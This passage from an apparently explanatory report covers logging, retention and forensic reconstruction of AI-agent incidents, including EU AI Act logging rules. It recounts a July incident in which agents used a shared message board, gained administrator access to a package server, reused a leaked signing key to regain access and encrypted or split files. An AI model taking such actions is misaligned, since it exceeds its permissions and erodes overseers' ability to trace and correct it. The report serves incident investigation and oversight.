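| Found the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The team's more detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, for a total of 101. The missing actions mostly had ordinary explanations. Three messages appeared 30 minutes to 3.5 hours after their author's transcript ended, and two came from a period that a reset had erased.

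The team estimated that they had identified who wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. That is reasonable, though with a sample of 100 the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent. The share of messages with a recorded action could be between about 86 and 97 per cent.

An earlier version of the test changed the investigation. It covered about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, and it found few of the writers of messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and estimated that the original transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a much simpler search for any use of the board. Without the test, the team might have written a confident account based on less than a third of the evidence.

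The test can't find agents that never used the board, because both the sample and the final search depended on it. It also relies on the board's records being complete. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but couldn't rule it out.

Other organisations could run the same test on any service that keeps its own log. They could sample 100 requests from the package server's log and look for each one in the agents' transcripts, then sample 100 actions from the transcripts and look for each one in the server's log. The first search would reveal actions missing from the transcripts, and the second would reveal false entries in the transcripts or gaps in the server's log.

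Even a small share of missing actions can leave gaps in the record of a long path. If 7 per cent of actions are missing at random, the chance that the log contains all four decisive lines in the example is about 75 per cent. For a path of 20 actions, the chance of a complete record is about 23 per cent. Losses in July came in stretches, which would leave more paths complete but make larger gaps in the others.

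### Storage and log reduction

The July transcripts were long for a person to read but would need little computer storage. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they would take up about 26 GB, at roughly four bytes per token. Operating system records are much larger. At nearly 16 GB per computer over six days, 1,000 computers would produce about 16 TB.

Downloaded files can make a log much larger, but the log needs only one copy of each. In July, agents downloaded the same 731 MB file to the launchpad and, a few hours later, to OpenAI's research environment. A log that stored results under their hashes would keep the file once and show that the two downloads were identical. This method fails when an agent encrypts a file or splits it into parts, as the agents did with a smaller archive, because the hashes no longer match.

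Removing data is riskier, because nobody knows in advance which link will matter. In the twelve-line log, nobody changed the configuration file, so even a sensible rule like King and Chen's, which hides unchanged files, would hide the source of T. An investigator can switch the rule off if it only affects the display, but can't recover the link if the rule kept it from being stored.

Merging repeated entries is much safer. The five refusals on lines 5–9 could become one entry with a count and the first and last times. The program should still keep any reply whose text differs, in case one of the refusals contained useful information.

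### Full recording, sampling and tiered retention

Many companies keep only a sample of their records to save money. OpenTelemetry lists the facts that matter most for deciding which records to keep and that should be available when an operation starts: the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server's address. None of these shows how the operation will end, so a program that decides at the start is as likely to discard the record of a decisive action as any other record.

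The table shows how different policies would affect the twelve-line log.

| Policy | Chance that all four decisive lines survive |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | Certain, until the deletion date |
| Keep 10% of actions at random | 1 in 10,000 |
| Keep every error and 10% of successes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Keep 10% of runs, each one complete | 1 in 10, or 1 in 100 if two agents shared the work |
| Keep everything for a while, then only the short records | Certain, but the full results disappear later |

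Keeping every error is sensible for finding software faults, but here it would preserve all seven refusals and probably lose the successful harmful path. Keeping a random sample of whole runs is better, except for finding rare events. If Anthropic had kept a random 1 per cent of the transcripts it searched, there would have been a 93 per cent chance of losing all seven runs with serious incidents.

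Under *tiered retention*, the last row of the table, a company keeps full prompts and results for a limited period. After that it keeps only the short records, with their times, identifiers, links and hashes. If an alert arrives during the first period, the company stops the deletion for every run connected to the alert by a credential or a message.

The July timeline suggests roughly how long the first period should be. By OpenAI's account, agents first wrote a file to its package server on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. They posted the first message on 12 May, used the server to reach outside machines on 26 May, and gained administrator access to it on 26 June. A 30-day limit would have preserved only the last of these events. The earlier ones weren't part of the successful path, but they help explain how the models came to use such a message board.

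Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar scheme, with longer periods for agents that can do more damage, such as those with access to users' accounts. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default, which would leave an investigator to rely on the customer's own records.

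Cleaning up data for analysis can destroy evidence. In their example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before the analysis, which makes sense when measuring a model's ability. But in July, several runs crashed or ended early after supplying information to other agents. Investigators should work from an untouched copy, and responders should make that copy before they wipe a compromised machine.

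### Secrets and private data

A complete log contains working secrets. The full result of line 4 includes T, so anyone who can read the log can use T until somebody cancels it. An intruder could use logged tokens much as agents based on a different OpenAI model used a signing key on 19 July. Those agents found the key in readable storage, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

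The logging program can replace secrets with their hashes, as in the record for line 10. But it has to detect them first, and T might look like any other random string in a configuration file. A filter that removed everything resembling a key could also leave an investigator unable to decrypt a payload whose key would otherwise have been in the same log. A reasonable compromise is to put hashes in the ordinary log and keep the full text encrypted in a separate store that few people can open.

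Storing the full text of prompts and results separately from the log's short records also helps with personal data. The text can include users' names, messages and medical or financial details, which a company may have to delete. Deleting an entry from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. If the chain covers only the short records and the hashes of the full text, the company can delete the text and leave the chain intact.

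Investigators don't always need their own copy of the data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting edited logs in incident reports and giving investigators the complete logs on request. OpenAI's arrangement with METR was partly similar. METR's team read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI reviewed what they published.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 12 says these systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the organisation using it monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different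 rule.

For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't specifically require a parent action, a link between a result and its later use, or protection against tampering.

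Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026. The first date is for the uses listed in the Act, and the second is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

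Even if the logging rules had been in force, they would probably not have covered the July agents. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. An ordinary programming agent may also fall outside the high-risk list.

A separate part of the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A provider with poor logs could comply with that wording while reporting very little of the chain.
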